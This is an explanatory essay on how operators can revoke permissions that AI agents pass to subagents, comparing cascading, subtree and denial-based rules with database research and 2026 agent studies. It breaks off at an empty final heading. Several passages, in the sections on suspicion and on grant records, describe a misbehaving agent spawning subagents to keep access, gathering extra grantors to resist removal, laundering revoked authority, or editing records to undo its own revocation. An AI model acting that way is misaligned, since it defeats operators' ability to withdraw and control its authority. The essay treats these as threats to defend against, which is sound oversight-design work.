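# Choosing how to revoke authority that AI agents pass on to subagents

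## How agents pass authority to subagents, and what revoking it means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, for example to read files, query databases or send messages. It needs permission for each of these actions, which ultimately comes from a person or company that controls the resource. Many agents now hand parts of their work to other agents, called subagents. A subagent also needs permission, and it usually gets some or all of the permissions the first agent holds. It may then start subagents of its own.

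Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission after someone has given it. This is simple with one owner and one agent, but once the agent has passed its permission on, the owner has to decide whether everyone further down should stop too. Some of them may be doing useful work unrelated to the problem. Designers of shared databases faced this decision in the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary for agents comes from them. A grant is a permission that one party gives another, with or without the right to pass it on, and the party that gives it is the grantor. The root is the party whose authority comes from no other grant in the system, usually the human operator or the owner of the resource.

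### How a subagent comes by its authority

The simplest way to pass on authority is inheritance, where the subagent starts with whatever its parent had. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, does this by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Create custom subagents*, a new subagent inherits the main conversation's tools and permission settings unless the user restricts it, for instance by listing allowed or forbidden tools. The user can also give a subagent access to an outside tool server that the session already uses, in which case the subagent shares the parent's connection. The server presumably cannot distinguish the subagent's requests from the parent's, which makes it harder to cut off only the subagent later. Subagents can also start their own subagents, up to a fixed limit of five levels below the main conversation.

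A tidier way to pass authority to a subagent is to give it a scoped token. A token is a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of permission, and its scope is the list of things the permission covers. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) extends OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for letting one program act for a user, so that a program can trade one token for another. The program sends its current token to an authorization server, names the service where it wants to use the new one, and can ask for a particular scope. The server checks the request and issues a second token. In the worked example, a front-end server swaps the token it received for one that suits a single back-end service and expires after a minute. The new token can also carry the chain of parties acting for the user, but the standard also allows impersonation, where the token identifies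 only the user to the receiving service.

Under the standard, exchanging an old token for a new one is a one-time event that does not tightly link the two. Each implementation decides whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one.

Some tokens let the holder narrow the authority they carry. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a preprint, gives the example of macaroons, which carry restrictions on who may use them and how, where and when. A coordinating agent can restrict a macaroon to a task, a time limit or a named recipient before passing it down, and the restriction holds as long as the service checking the token can interpret it. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), another preprint, a grantor can hand over everything, attach a condition such as "only for data in the EU", or cap the number of times recipients may pass the permission on.

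It is less clear whether a handoff passes on authority. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a handoff lets one agent delegate a task to another. OpenAI's *Handoffs* gives the example of a customer-support agent that makes the handoff by calling a tool named `transfer_to_refund_agent`. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this with a pattern in which a manager agent stays in charge and calls specialists as helpers. The choice of pattern determines which agent answers the user, but not whether a permission has passed between agents. The refund agent may be able to issue refunds only because a developer gave it that tool, in which case the agent that calls it gains the use of a power it never held. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a preprint that proposes a revocation scheme for agents and tests a prototype of it, counts an event in such a framework as a delegation only when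 it records who called whom and for what permission.

Actual deployments are often less orderly than any of these. An O'Reilly article describes an agent that receives a token and delegates to a second agent, which starts a third. Each step either reuses the original token, which grants too much authority, or has no token, which leaves nothing to track. The article's author has a stake in the problem, having begun developing a token protocol to fix it.

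### Grant and revoke in databases

In *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, Griffiths and Wade (1976) worked out rules for granting and revoking authority in System R, an IBM research database. Database systems in 2005 still used the mechanism essentially unchanged, according to *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, a set of Purdue University course slides from that year.

In System R, a table's creator controlled permissions on it, rather than a central administrator. The creator started as the only user with any privileges on the table and held all of them (reading, inserting, deleting and so on). The creator could grant any of these to another user and could add a "grant option", which let the recipient grant the privilege to others. Without the option, the database refused any attempt to pass the privilege on. A user might receive the read privilege with the option from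 one grantor and the insert privilege without it from another, and could then share only the read privilege.

A grant graph shows each party as a point and each grant as an arrow from grantor to recipient. In System R, every graph began at the table's creator. Without revocation, the database would have needed at most two rows for each user and table, one for privileges the user could pass on and one for the rest. But grantors could revoke only the grants they had made, so the database also had to store who had granted what. Such an entry, called a grant record, shows that a grant exists, who made it and what it depends on.

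Griffiths and Wade defined revocation as leaving the records as if the grant had never occurred. Revoking a grant therefore also revokes any later grants that the recipient could not have made without it. The recipient keeps the privilege only if some chain of grants leads back to the creator without passing through the revoker. Checking only whether the recipient still holds another grant would fail when two users have granted the same privilege to each other, because each would appear to have a source even if neither had a chain to the creator.

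To avoid tracing every chain, System R stamped each grant with a time. Suppose a user X receives the right to delete rows at time 20, passes it to Y at time 25, and receives it again from a different grantor at time 30. If the first grantor then revokes its grant, X keeps the right because of the grant at time 30, but Y loses it because X's remaining grant came after X passed the right to Y.

Griffiths and Wade saw a drawback in their own rule. A grantor may give X a privilege so that X can give it to Y, and may expect Y to lose it when the grant to X is revoked. But Y keeps the privilege if X held an earlier grant from someone else, and the grantor cannot look up X's other grants. They therefore let users label a grant. Revoking a labelled grant removes the onward grants with the same label, even if the recipient holds the same privilege from an unlabelled source. They took the idea from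 capability systems, in which holders copy permissions for one another, and withdrawing one copy also withdraws all copies made from it, directly or indirectly.

System R checked a user's permission on a table once per transaction (a group of commands that the database treats as a unit) and remembered the answer, so a revocation that arrived after the check had no effect until the transaction ended. Withdrawing authority is therefore a separate task from stopping work in progress. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a 2026 preprint, makes the same point about agents: even a revocation that reaches every descendant can miss a message or a reservation that has already left the group.

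### What changes when the grant is a role

Many organisations attach permissions to roles, such as professor or secretary, and then give people the roles. Delegation in such a system can pass on membership of a role instead of a single privilege. Zhang, Ahn and Chu, in *A rule based framework for role based delegation*, modelled this kind of delegation, including hierarchies of roles and delegation over several steps. Ben Ghorbel-Talbi, Cuppens and colleagues (2010), in *Managing Delegation in Access Control Models*, distinguish delegating a role from delegating a single right. In their example, a professor lets his secretary update his students' notes, which is one of the many rights his role carries. Roles can also increase the number of people who can revoke a grant, because a system may let any member of the grantor's role withdraw it. Ben Ghorbel-Talbi and colleagues express cascading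 revocation as a standing condition that a delegated right is valid only while the grantor still has it, so later grants lapse without anyone having to delete them. This literature is mostly about delegation between people. Barka and Sandhu (2000), in *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models*, mentioned machine-to-machine delegation as a possibility but addressed only delegation between humans.

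### Seven parties and four rules

Suppose an operator, O, owns a customer database. O gives permission to read it to agent A, which prepares reports, and agent B, which answers billing questions. A and B each pass the permission to C, a shared query specialist, and C passes it to D. Only A passes it to E. E then gives F a copy of its credential, the token or key that proves its permission, and nobody records the transfer.

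```
O --> A --> C --> D
O --> B --> C
      A --> E - - > F   (copied credential, no record)
```

The part from O to D is an ordinary structure, with the same shape as a graph that Liu and colleagues use. They mention a task agent that draws authority from both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. C is difficult because two arrows lead to it, so it may keep its authority after losing one of them. F is difficult because its grant has no record, unlike the other six in this system. This makes it an unrecorded grant, which is authority that a subagent can use although no current grant record shows it.

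When someone withdraws one of the recorded grants, four rules give different answers about the rest.

- Non-cascading revocation withdraws one party's permission while the grants that party made stay in force.
- Weak cascading revocation withdraws a grant and everything that depended on it, while sparing anyone who still has another valid chain from a root.
- Strong cascading revocation also removes grants from other grantors when those grantors depend on the revoker.
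- Subtree revocation removes every party below the withdrawn grant, whatever other grants they hold.

The distinctions behind the first three come from a classification by Hagström and colleagues, which *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"* (Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum, 2019) restates step by step. The classification sorts revocations by whether they reach past the direct recipient, whether they override other grantors, and whether they delete a grant or block it. Each distinction has two options, which gives eight schemes.

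In their version of non-cascading revocation, when a grantor loses its permission, the system deletes the grants it made and reissues them in the revoker's name, because a grant needs a grantor who is entitled to make it. The revoker then becomes the direct grantor to parties it may never have chosen.

Strong revocation takes into account whether a grantor depends on the revoker. In this scheme, a grantor depends on the revoker when every chain from the root to that grantor passes through the revoker, so a single chain that bypasses the revoker makes the grantor independent.

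For weak cascading revocation Liu and colleagues give a formula. Let $G$ be the grant graph, $e$ the grant that someone withdraws, and $\mathrm{reach}(G)$ the set of agents that at least one chain of valid grants connects to a root. The agents that should lose authority are then

$$\mathrm{reach}(G) \setminus \mathrm{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}),$$

that is, those with a chain before the withdrawal and none after it. The formula assumes that one valid chain is enough, so a system that demands two approvals for the same permission needs a different one. It also ignores time. In the System R example above, Y would keep the right to delete rows, because a chain to Y exists today through X's later grant, whereas System R takes the right away because that chain came too late. Two designers can both implement "weak cascading" in good faith and disagree about Y.

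Subtree revocation comes from the capability systems that Griffiths and Wade imitated with their labels. It suits designs in which each agent has exactly one parent, such as the Agent Passport System, a current proposal that Liu and colleagues cite. Subtree and weak cascading revocation remove different agents only when some agent has more than one parent, as C does.

"Strong" has an unrelated meaning in some role-based models. *Scalable Role-based Access Control Using The EOS Blockchain* (2020) considers someone who holds both a junior role and a senior one. Weak revocation of the junior role removes only that role, while strong revocation also removes the senior role. In this sense, "strong" describes how much one person loses and has no bearing on other people's grants. Anyone who finds "strong revocation" in a product's manual should check which meaning the vendor intends.

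### What the revoker has to settle

Before revoking a grant, someone has to decide which other grants should end with it. The answer depends heavily on the reason for revoking. Over-revocation stops legitimate work by cutting off a party that should have kept its authority. Under-revocation is a security failure, because a party that should have lost its authority still has it.

A rule about chains can act only on grants that someone has recorded, and none of the rules above can reach F from the records. Even systems that keep careful records may describe their grants differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft specification, notes that existing OAuth standards provide pieces for recording who acts for whom, but no consistent way to do so across token types.

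Finally, revocation depends on who controls the grant records. System R wrote every grant into its own tables, so a revoker had to trust only the database. An agent system may leave the record-keeping to the agents, and an agent that can edit the records may be able to undo the revocation of its own authority.

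## Matching the revocation rule to the reason for revoking

An operator may withdraw an agent's permission because its task has ended, because the agent has moved to other work, because the operator suspects that the agent has been compromised or has misbehaved, or because a whole line of work has to stop. The agent loses the permission in all four cases, but what should happen to its subagents depends on how far the reason counts against the grants the agent made earlier. Suspecting the agent gives the operator reason to doubt every one of those grants, but moving it to other work does not.

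*Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies revocations by propagation (whether they reach past the direct recipient), dominance (whether they override other grantors) and resilience (whether they hold against later grants).

### What each rule does to the example

In the customer-database example, C holds grants from both A and B and has passed the permission to D. E holds a grant only from A. The table lists who loses the permission under each rule, first when the operator O revokes A's permission and then when A revokes only its grant to C.

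| Rule | O revokes A | A revokes only its grant to C |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cascading | A | nobody |
| Weak cascading | A, E | nobody |
| Strong cascading | A, C, D, E | nobody |
| Subtree | A, C, D, E | C, D |

F is missing from the table because no record shows that it was granted authority. Under weak cascading, C keeps its authority when O revokes A's, because a chain of grants still reaches C through B. D keeps its authority because C does.

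The strong row is less obvious. In Cramer and colleagues' restatement of the classification, a strong cascading revocation first deletes the grant the revoker names, here O's grant to A. It then deletes the grants A can no longer make, to C and E. Finally, it deletes every other grant held by anyone who has just lost one, unless the grantor is independent of the revoker. C has lost A's grant and has one left, from B. Every chain to B starts at O, so B is not independent of O, and B's grant to C is deleted too. D then loses its only source. B keeps its own permission because the procedure deletes no grant to B.

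A reader could miss this because the prose version of the rule describes a party who "loses a permission", and C still has B's grant at that moment. The formal specification shows more clearly that deleting one grant is enough to put the party's other grants at risk.

When A revokes its grant to C, C keeps its authority under the same test. B has a chain from O that avoids A, so B is independent of A and its grant to C stands. Subtree revocation doesn't apply this test, so it removes both C and D.

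Every party depends on the root, so strong cascading and subtree revocation remove the same parties when the root revokes. The difference between them matters only when an agent further down revokes. Strong revocation can reach surprisingly far. If E had also passed its permission to B, O's strong revocation of A would delete even O's direct grant to B, because B would have lost a grant from E. A misbehaving agent could therefore make its own removal more damaging by passing permissions to its peers.

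Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, treat this behaviour as a defect. In their example, an owner has authorised two users. The first user is about to pass the permission to the second, and the owner is about to apply a strong revocation to the first. If the owner revokes first, the second user is unaffected. If the first user passes the permission on first, the second user loses everything, including the permission that came directly from the owner. They argue that the order of two nearly simultaneous actions should not matter so much to the second user when the revocation is aimed at the first.

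They also argue from the purpose of dominance. Strong and weak revocation are supposed to differ only in how they treat other people's grants to the party the revoker names. When O revokes A, only O has granted A anything, so the strong and weak versions should have the same result. Cramer and Casini redefine strong revocation this way, and under their definitions only A and E are removed in the example. To remove C as well, O would have to revoke C by name, which would override the grants from both A and B.

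I would not call either version wrong for agents, but they do different jobs.

The version by Hagström and colleagues suits a revoker who wants to remove authority from everyone A has dealt with. Cramer and Casini's narrower version is enough if the revoker only wants to override every grant to one particular agent.

### Reassigned agents and finished tasks

System R offered only cascading revocation. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, added non-cascading revocation because they found cascading too disruptive for ordinary staff changes. In their example, an employee is promoted, gaining some permissions and losing others. If the loss cascades, everyone who received one of the lost permissions from that employee loses it too, as does everyone further down the chain. Somebody then has to issue all those grants again, and application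 programs that relied on them stop being valid, even though only one person's job has changed.

Under their rule, the revoker takes over only the grants that could have depended on the permission being withdrawn. Suppose a user receives a permission from one colleague at time 40 and from another at time 60, and passes it on at times 50 and 70. If the second colleague revokes without cascading, the grant made at time 70 gains a record in that colleague's name. The grant made at time 50 does not, because it came before the second colleague's grant and so must have depended on the first colleague's.

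In the customer-database example, O would take over A's grants to C and E. Bertino and colleagues recognised this as an accountability problem. They suggest telling the revoker which grants are about to be put in its name, or logging who originally made them.

Another rule lets a successor manage a predecessor's grants without first being recorded as the grantor. Under a 2008 proposal for XACML, a language for writing access policies, administrators may revoke any policy that they could have created themselves, whoever issued it. A message on a mailing list of OASIS, a standards body, summarises the proposal.

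The promotion example only partly applies to agents. A promoted employee's former colleagues continue doing their own jobs, whereas a subagent often works for the agent that started it and reports back to it. If O reassigns A and leaves E in place, A may still be able to get customer records by asking E, even though A no longer has permission to access them. Non-cascading revocation therefore suits a reassignment when another agent or a person takes over directing E's work. If E still answers to A, O should revoke E's permission too.

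When a task is finished, the grants made for it no longer have a purpose. Once A's report is complete, E has no reason to read the database, but non-cascading revocation would let it keep that permission. Weak cascading fits better because it removes E's permission but keeps C's, which C still needs to answer billing questions for B. This works cleanly only if each grant is for one task. If A used the same permission for two reports and only one is complete, withdrawing it also takes it away from the unfinished report. The labels that Griffiths and Wade proposed for System R would help, because O could give each report its own label and revoke by label.

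### Suspicion of an agent

Cramer and Casini say that the permissions an employee has granted to others should remain in force when he changes jobs, but that a user's grants should be revoked if he has abused his rights. They offer this as an intuition to motivate their definitions and don't support it with a survey or trial. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) opens with the same two cases.

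The intuition has a sound basis because choosing whom to trust with a permission is a use of authority, and the revoker no longer trusts how the suspect agent used its authority. A compromise, unlike a job change, also gives reason to suspect that the agent created a subagent to keep access after its own removal.

This is a good argument against non-cascading revocation, but it does not settle what should happen to C. Under weak cascading, C keeps its permission because B also granted it and nobody suspects B. That is enough if the worry is that A chose its recipients badly, since an agent in good standing independently made the same choice. But an attacker who controls A may also have sent C harmful instructions, and B's grant is no evidence about the instructions C is now following. If that is the worry, C and D should stop until someone has checked them. A dishonest agent could also exploit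 weak cascading by collecting extra grantors to make itself harder to remove.

An agent often becomes suspect only from a particular date. If an attacker took over A on Tuesday, the grants A made on Monday were sound, and deleting them interrupts work and improves security only if the date is wrong. None of the four rules distinguishes Monday's grants from Tuesday's. A system that timestamps each grant, as System R did, has the information to do so, and an investigator who trusts the date could restore the earlier grants first.

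### Stopping a whole line of work

Suppose O discovers that the reports A prepares are unlawful and orders all work on them to stop. Weak cascading removes A and E, but if C is halfway through a query for A, it can finish the query with its permission from B. The database checks whether C may read the records, and the permission in this example doesn't identify which job the query is for.

Subtree revocation stops C and D as well, but it also interrupts the billing work C was doing for B, which O did not want to stop. O can accept that interruption and let B grant the permission to C again once the report queries have ended. If B instead renews the grant automatically as soon as C's calls fail, C may resume the unfinished query.

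Using separate permissions for separate jobs would avoid most of the difficulty. If C held one permission for reports and another for billing, and the database could identify which one each query used, O could withdraw everything under the reporting permission without interrupting billing. When the system cannot separate permissions this way, subtree revocation is the right choice for a stop order.

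### Whether cascading should be the default

An operator who has to act quickly may not yet know the reason for revoking, so a system needs a default. The case for cascading starts from the premise that derived authority should not outlive its source. Bertino and colleagues build a version of this into their model by requiring every grant to trace back to the owner through a chain of earlier grants. They require this because only the grantor can revoke a grant, which means that nobody may be able to withdraw one with no valid chain behind it.

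The word "source" is ambiguous. A was entitled to grant the permission to E, and E had a proper use for it. O then moved A to other work. E's source could mean A, which is gone, or O's authority over the database, which remains. Non-cascading revocation keeps the chain intact by putting O in A's place. The premise rules out grants with no chain to a root, and neither cascading nor non-cascading revocation leaves any such grants.

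Cascading follows only if we also assume that E's authority depends on A still holding the permission. That assumption is reasonable if O allowed the grant to E only because A would supervise it, but much less reasonable if O would have approved E directly. Griffiths and Wade's principle that revocation should leave things as if the grant had never occurred has the same limit. It suits a grant that O should never have made, but O's grant to A was correct at the time, and so was everything A did with it.

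The other premise is that a stop order must also stop subagents. This is true, but it applies only when the operator wants a stop, and a reassignment is not one. It is also a problem for defenders of weak cascading, because weak cascading spares subagents too, and C and D carry on in the example. The premise therefore supports subtree revocation for stop orders and has no bearing on the other cases.

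The remaining argument, from uncertainty, is the most persuasive of the three. O can grant E's permission again if it was wrong to remove it, but O cannot get back customer records that E leaks. For permissions to read confidential data, this favours cascading until someone establishes the reason for revoking. The case for cascading is weaker when the interruption itself would do lasting harm, for example when a subagent is halfway through moving records between two systems. The harm from cascading also depends on how much legitimate work the subagents are doing, which would have to be measured.

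Cascading is therefore a sensible default when the reason for a revocation is unknown, provided the operator can choose another rule when the reason is known. Bertino and colleagues took a similar position for databases and wanted both kinds of revocation to be available. A reassignment should be an explicit exception, with a named party taking responsibility for the grants that stay.

### Deleting a grant or denying it

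Deleting A's permission does not prevent A from getting it back. B still holds the permission and may pass it on, so B could grant it to A an hour later, perhaps because A asked for help with a query. If O revoked A's permission out of suspicion, the revocation has then failed, even though every deletion worked.

O can prevent this with a standing denial, which records that A may not have the permission. Later grants to A then have no effect until O withdraws the denial. In the access-control literature, this record is called a negative authorization, and a revocation that uses one is called resilient.

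Whether the denial holds depends on how the system resolves conflicts between grants and denials. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, list several policies from earlier work, and the differences between them are large:

- If grants take precedence, O's denial cancels only O's own grant to A, so a grant from B still works.
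- If denials take precedence, O's denial defeats every grant to A.
- If the newest record takes precedence, B can undo the denial by making a new grant.
- If predecessors take precedence, O's denial defeats B's grant because B's authority comes from O. A denial that B issued against A would leave O's grant to A untouched.

An operator who relies on a "block" button needs to know which of these policies it applies. The choice is also tied to dominance, because a lasting revocation has to be able to override other grantors' permissions. Cramer and Casini point out that a revocation cannot be both weak and resilient, because a weak revocation leaves other grantors' permissions alone, while a resilient one has to defeat permissions that they issue later.

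A denial is appropriate when an agent is under suspicion or while a stop order is in force. Deletion is better when a task is finished, because O will want to grant the permission again when the next report is due, and a forgotten denial would block that grant. Deletion is also better when a reassigned agent may return to its old work.

Two denials can also fail to block the agent they both target. Suppose A and B each deny D permission to read the database, and C, which has grants from both of them, passes the permission to D. Every chain to D runs through an agent that has denied it, so D should have no access, but the definition by Hagström and colleagues still allows it. C counts as independent of A because of the chain through B, and as independent of B because of the chain through A, so neither denial cancels C's grant. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues identify this as a security threat.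 The safe definition, from earlier work by Cramer and others, accepts a chain only if nobody in it has denied a party further along.

Cramer and colleagues prove that, under this safe definition, deciding whether a party has access is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of parties. The difficulty disappears if the system caps chains at a fixed length, or arranges the parties in a tree where each can receive grants only from the party directly above it.

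### Suspending a permission while someone investigates

A denial can also be temporary, which is useful when the operator suspects an agent but has no proof. In the model by Bertino and colleagues, a denial blocks a user's existing grants without deleting them, and they become usable again when the denial ends. An operator who suspends the wrong agent can therefore undo the mistake by withdrawing one denial. With deletion, the operator would have to recreate the agent's grant and every grant deleted with it.

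Models differ on what happens to subagents during a suspension. Under Bertino and colleagues' rule, if O suspends A, C and E keep working unless O issues separate denials to stop them. A can no longer use the permission or pass it on, but it also cannot revoke the grants it made to C and E. In the 2014 model by Cramer and colleagues, a cascading denial also makes A's onward grants inactive. E stops, C keeps working through its grant from B, and lifting the denial restores both A and E. This design suits an investigation better because it gives the protection of weak cascading revocation and is easy to undo. If the operator fears that A has misled C, it can also suspend C directly.

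A system that uses denials needs a rule for who may issue them. Bertino and colleagues let any user who can pass a permission on also deny it to others. They concede that this may be too permissive, since such a user could deny access to everyone except the table's creator. An attacker who controlled A could use the same power against B. Bertino and colleagues suggest making the right to issue denials a separate privilege. Cramer and Casini similarly require a separate right to perform the revocations that override all other grantors.

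Conversely, a party can have the power to deny access without the power to grant it. *Distributed Autoepistemic Logic* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2023) describes a professor who gives a doctoral student access to a resource unless a supervising postdoc denies it, for instance because the student misuses it. An operator could give a monitoring agent the same role over A. The monitor could then suspend A's access to the database within seconds but could never grant access to anyone.

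Under such an arrangement, a service has to check for denials as well as grants. Cramer and colleagues note that in many systems the party asking for access presents a proof made up of signed statements. These can prove that O granted A the permission, but not that the monitor hasn't denied it, because A could leave the denial out. The service has to consult a central store of statements or ask the monitor directly. An agent's token can likewise carry evidence of a grant, but the service has to look elsewhere for a denial.

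## How much legitimate work cascading revocation interrupts

The case for cascading by default weakens if cascading often stops legitimate work. The most direct evidence comes from an August 2026 preprint on VERA, in which Liu and colleagues applied several revocation rules to the same grant graphs and counted the agents that each rule wrongly cut off or wrongly spared. They tested their own prototype on workflows they had set up themselves, so the results are better evidence of how the rules go wrong than of how often they go wrong in practice.

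### The agents that should lose authority

Liu and colleagues measure every rule against weak cascading revocation. The target is therefore $T(e, G) = \mathrm{reach}(G) \setminus \mathrm{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$, the agents that have a chain to a root before grant $e$ is withdrawn but not after. They prove that these are exactly the agents with authority whose every chain used $e$. An agent in the target has no chain left after the withdrawal. Any chain that avoided $e$ would still be intact, so all of the agent's chains must have used $e$. Conversely, if an agent has authority and all of its chains used $e$, removing $e$ breaks them all, so the agent loses its authority and belongs in the target.

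A program can find the target by tracing the graph twice, once with the grant and once without it. The prototype did this in about two milliseconds on generated graphs of 2,000 agents, so finding the target takes little computation once the records are available.

If $M$ is the set of agents that a rule removes, over-revocation is $|M \setminus T|$, the number of agents removed that should have stayed. Under-revocation is $|T \setminus M|$, the number that stayed but should have been removed. The table applies both measures to subtree revocation for each of the six recorded grants in the customer-database example.

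| Grant withdrawn | Should lose authority | Subtree revocation removes | Wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O to A | A, E | A, C, D, E | C, D |
| O to B | B | B, C, D | C, D |
| A to C | nobody | C, D | C, D |
| B to C | nobody | C, D | C, D |
| C to D | D | D | nobody |
| A to E | E | E | nobody |

Subtree revocation gives the right result for only two of the six withdrawals, even though C is the only agent with more than one grantor, because a shared agent affects the result for every grant above it. If the records are complete, the errors are all unnecessary revocations, since any agent that depended entirely on the withdrawn grant is below it, where subtree revocation will find it.

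Under-revocation occurs when a cascade stops at an organisation's boundary. An OAuth server, for example, revokes the tokens it issued, but other organisations run their own servers. Suppose B did not exist and another company ran D. If A withdrew its grant to C, both C and D should lose the permission, but a cascade confined to A's company would revoke C's permission and leave D's in place.

These counts include every departure from weak cascading as an error, so they overstate subtree revocation's errors when the operator has issued a stop order.

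### What the LangGraph tests found

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, in LangGraph, a framework for building workflows out of agents. Seven combinations came from separate families of workflow, and the other 18 came from a three-by-six grid of customer-support cases. They extracted 2,000 grants from the 500 runs. The grants were spread over 20 domains that stood for different organisations.

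In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had several grantors, and in eight, agents from different organisations shared a subagent. Liu and colleagues then tested 1,960 withdrawals of a single grant. Subtree revocation removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of them, and revocation confined to one organisation's domain did so in 49.0%. In all 880 withdrawals whose effects should have crossed a boundary between organisations, the confined version failed to remove at least one agent it should have.

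They also selected 320 withdrawals in which the recipient still held a valid grant from someone else. Subtree revocation cut off the recipient in all 320 cases, and VERA's rule kept it in every case. Subtree revocation always removes the recipient, and VERA's rule never removes an agent that still has a valid chain, so both results were guaranteed. The test does show that the prototype applied its rule correctly to recorded runs.

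The repeats were deterministic, so they test whether the software behaves consistently but add no new workflows. The 1,960 withdrawals are probably 98 different ones repeated 20 times each, of which subtree revocation got 35 right. The 320 are probably 16 different ones, also repeated 20 times each.

Liu and colleagues also average over the 25 combinations, so that workflows with many grants don't dominate. On that measure, subtree revocation removed too many agents in 46.9% of withdrawals (95% confidence interval 29.3% to 64.8%). Even this wide interval is weak evidence about other deployments, because Liu and colleagues chose all the combinations and most are variations on customer support.

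They also extracted graphs from the code of 28 LangGraph applications written by other people. Of the 47 graphs, 31 contained an agent or step with more than one arrow leading to it. Many graphs contained loops, which VERA's model doesn't allow, so they could test revocation on only 18. Eight of those had such an agent or step, and subtree revocation gave the wrong result for 54.9% of the arrows.

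Liu and colleagues call this lower-bound evidence because reading the code can miss connections that a program makes only while running. But it could also overstate how often grants are shared, because a step doesn't necessarily get its permission from the step before it. The applications show that shared steps are common in LangGraph code, which makes shared grants plausible, but no one has measured how common shared grants are in production.

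Subtree revocation can wrongly remove more agents as the system grows. On randomly generated graphs with a few highly connected agents, it wrongly removed an average of 5.9 agents in the smallest and sparsest graphs, which had 100 agents, and 79.7 in the largest and densest, which had 2,000. Liu and colleagues present these graphs as stress tests and don't claim that they resemble real deployments.

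All of these figures are counts of agents, but an operator deciding whether to cascade cares about interrupted work. Cutting off C counts the same whether C is idle or halfway through a billing query for a waiting customer. An operator would have to account for the value of each agent's work, and the effort of restarting it, before comparing the interruption with the harm from a leak.

### Withdrawing several grants at once

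A system that correctly computes the target for each grant on its own can still make a mistake when it withdraws several together. Suppose O discovers that someone has stolen the keys of both A and B, and withdraws their grants to C at the same time. Removing either grant alone cuts off nobody, because C still has the other. If the system computes the two results separately and combines them, it removes nobody, even though C and D no longer have a chain to O.

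The system therefore has to remove the whole set of grants, $R$, before it traces the graph again:

$$T(R, G) = \mathrm{reach}(G) \setminus \mathrm{reach}(G \setminus R).$$

Processing the withdrawals one after another also works if each calculation starts from the graph the previous one produced. Once A's grant is gone, removing B's correctly cuts off C and D. Processing the withdrawals in parallel is risky, for instance on two servers that each hold a copy of the original graph.

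Liu and colleagues measured this failure on 200 random graphs of 80 agents each. They sampled 39,991 sets of two to four grants, all leading to the same agent within each set. Combining the separate results left at least one agent with authority it should have lost in 21.25% of cases on average. A typical failure missed one agent, and the worst missed five. In many of the other cases, the shared agent presumably had another grantor outside the set and was entitled to keep its authority.

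The 21.25% depends on how they generated the graphs and chose the sets, and they present the problem as a corner case. In the 18 graphs from other people's applications, the problem affected eight of 33 pairs of incoming arrows. It matters more than these rates suggest, because operators are most likely to withdraw several grants together when shutting down a project or responding to a stolen key, and a missed agent could then do real damage.

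### Sparing agents that have another grant

Using VERA's target in place of subtree revocation would avoid interrupting C, but the system would then have to remember who granted what to whom. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows why a list of current permissions is not enough by comparing histories that lead to the same list. Suppose O grants a permission to A, and A passes it to C. In a second history, O also grants it to C directly. A and C have the same current permissions in both histories, but if O revokes A's permission, C should lose the permission in the first history and keep it in the second.

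They prove that, without revocation, the memory an exact system needs grows in proportion to the number of agents, and that with revocation and no limit on the number of grantors, it grows with the square of that number.

For 1,000 agents, a complete table of who has granted one permission to whom takes only about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Keeping the table complete is harder, and a missing entry for B's grant would make C look dependent on A alone. VERA's prototype adds signed checks to catch such omissions.

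A system can also easily lose this information when it condenses its history for a language model. Choi and colleagues gave four open-weight models pairs of histories with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers after the same revocation. The models saw extracts of at most 256 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) and answered correctly for both histories in at most two of 16 pairs. When a trusted source also supplied the correct decision, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. In a related run with GPT-5.6, the two extracts in each pair were identical, so no model could have told them apart. A system that spares shared agents should therefore take the decision from the grant records rather than ask an agent to infer it from a summary.

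Sparing C also creates a security risk, because C may use B's permission to continue a job that A started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* describes this as laundering the withdrawn authority through the shared agent. It proposes requiring the system to move C's work explicitly to a source of authority that is still valid.

### When authority needs several approvals

VERA's target assumes that any one grant is enough. Suppose instead that the database accepts C's queries only when both A and B have approved them. If A withdraws its approval, C and D should both lose their authority. But a chain through B remains, so a system that follows the formula exactly would revoke neither agent's authority.

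Liu and colleagues state this restriction, and joint approval is common enough that designers can't ignore it. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agent systems, gives the example of a purchase that needs authorization from the requester, approval from a manager and a budget release from the finance department. It warns against software that silently treats such approvals as alternatives. In *Overlaying Governance*, a delegation can require approval from a set number of people in a group.

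One representation covers all these cases. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* proposes listing, for each piece of authority, the smallest sets of roots that are sufficient to support it. The same method works with grantors in place of roots:

- If A or B alone is enough, the list is {A}, {B}.
- If both have to approve, the list is {A, B}.
- If any two of three managers have to approve, the list contains the three possible pairs.

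A withdrawal eliminates every set that contains the withdrawn party, and the authority survives if at least one set remains. If the authority requires two of three managers, the first withdrawal leaves one valid pair, and a second ends the authority.

Requiring any five of ten approvers would make the list 252 sets long, so it makes more sense to store just the number of approvers required. A bigger practical problem is that two arrows leading to C look the same whether C needs both grants or only one. Whoever makes the grants has to record which applies. If nobody did, assuming C needs only one risks leaving it with authority it should have lost, and assuming it needs both risks stopping it unnecessarily. For access to confidential records, an unnecessary stop is usually easier to repair than access that should have ended.

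### Handing grants to a new grantor

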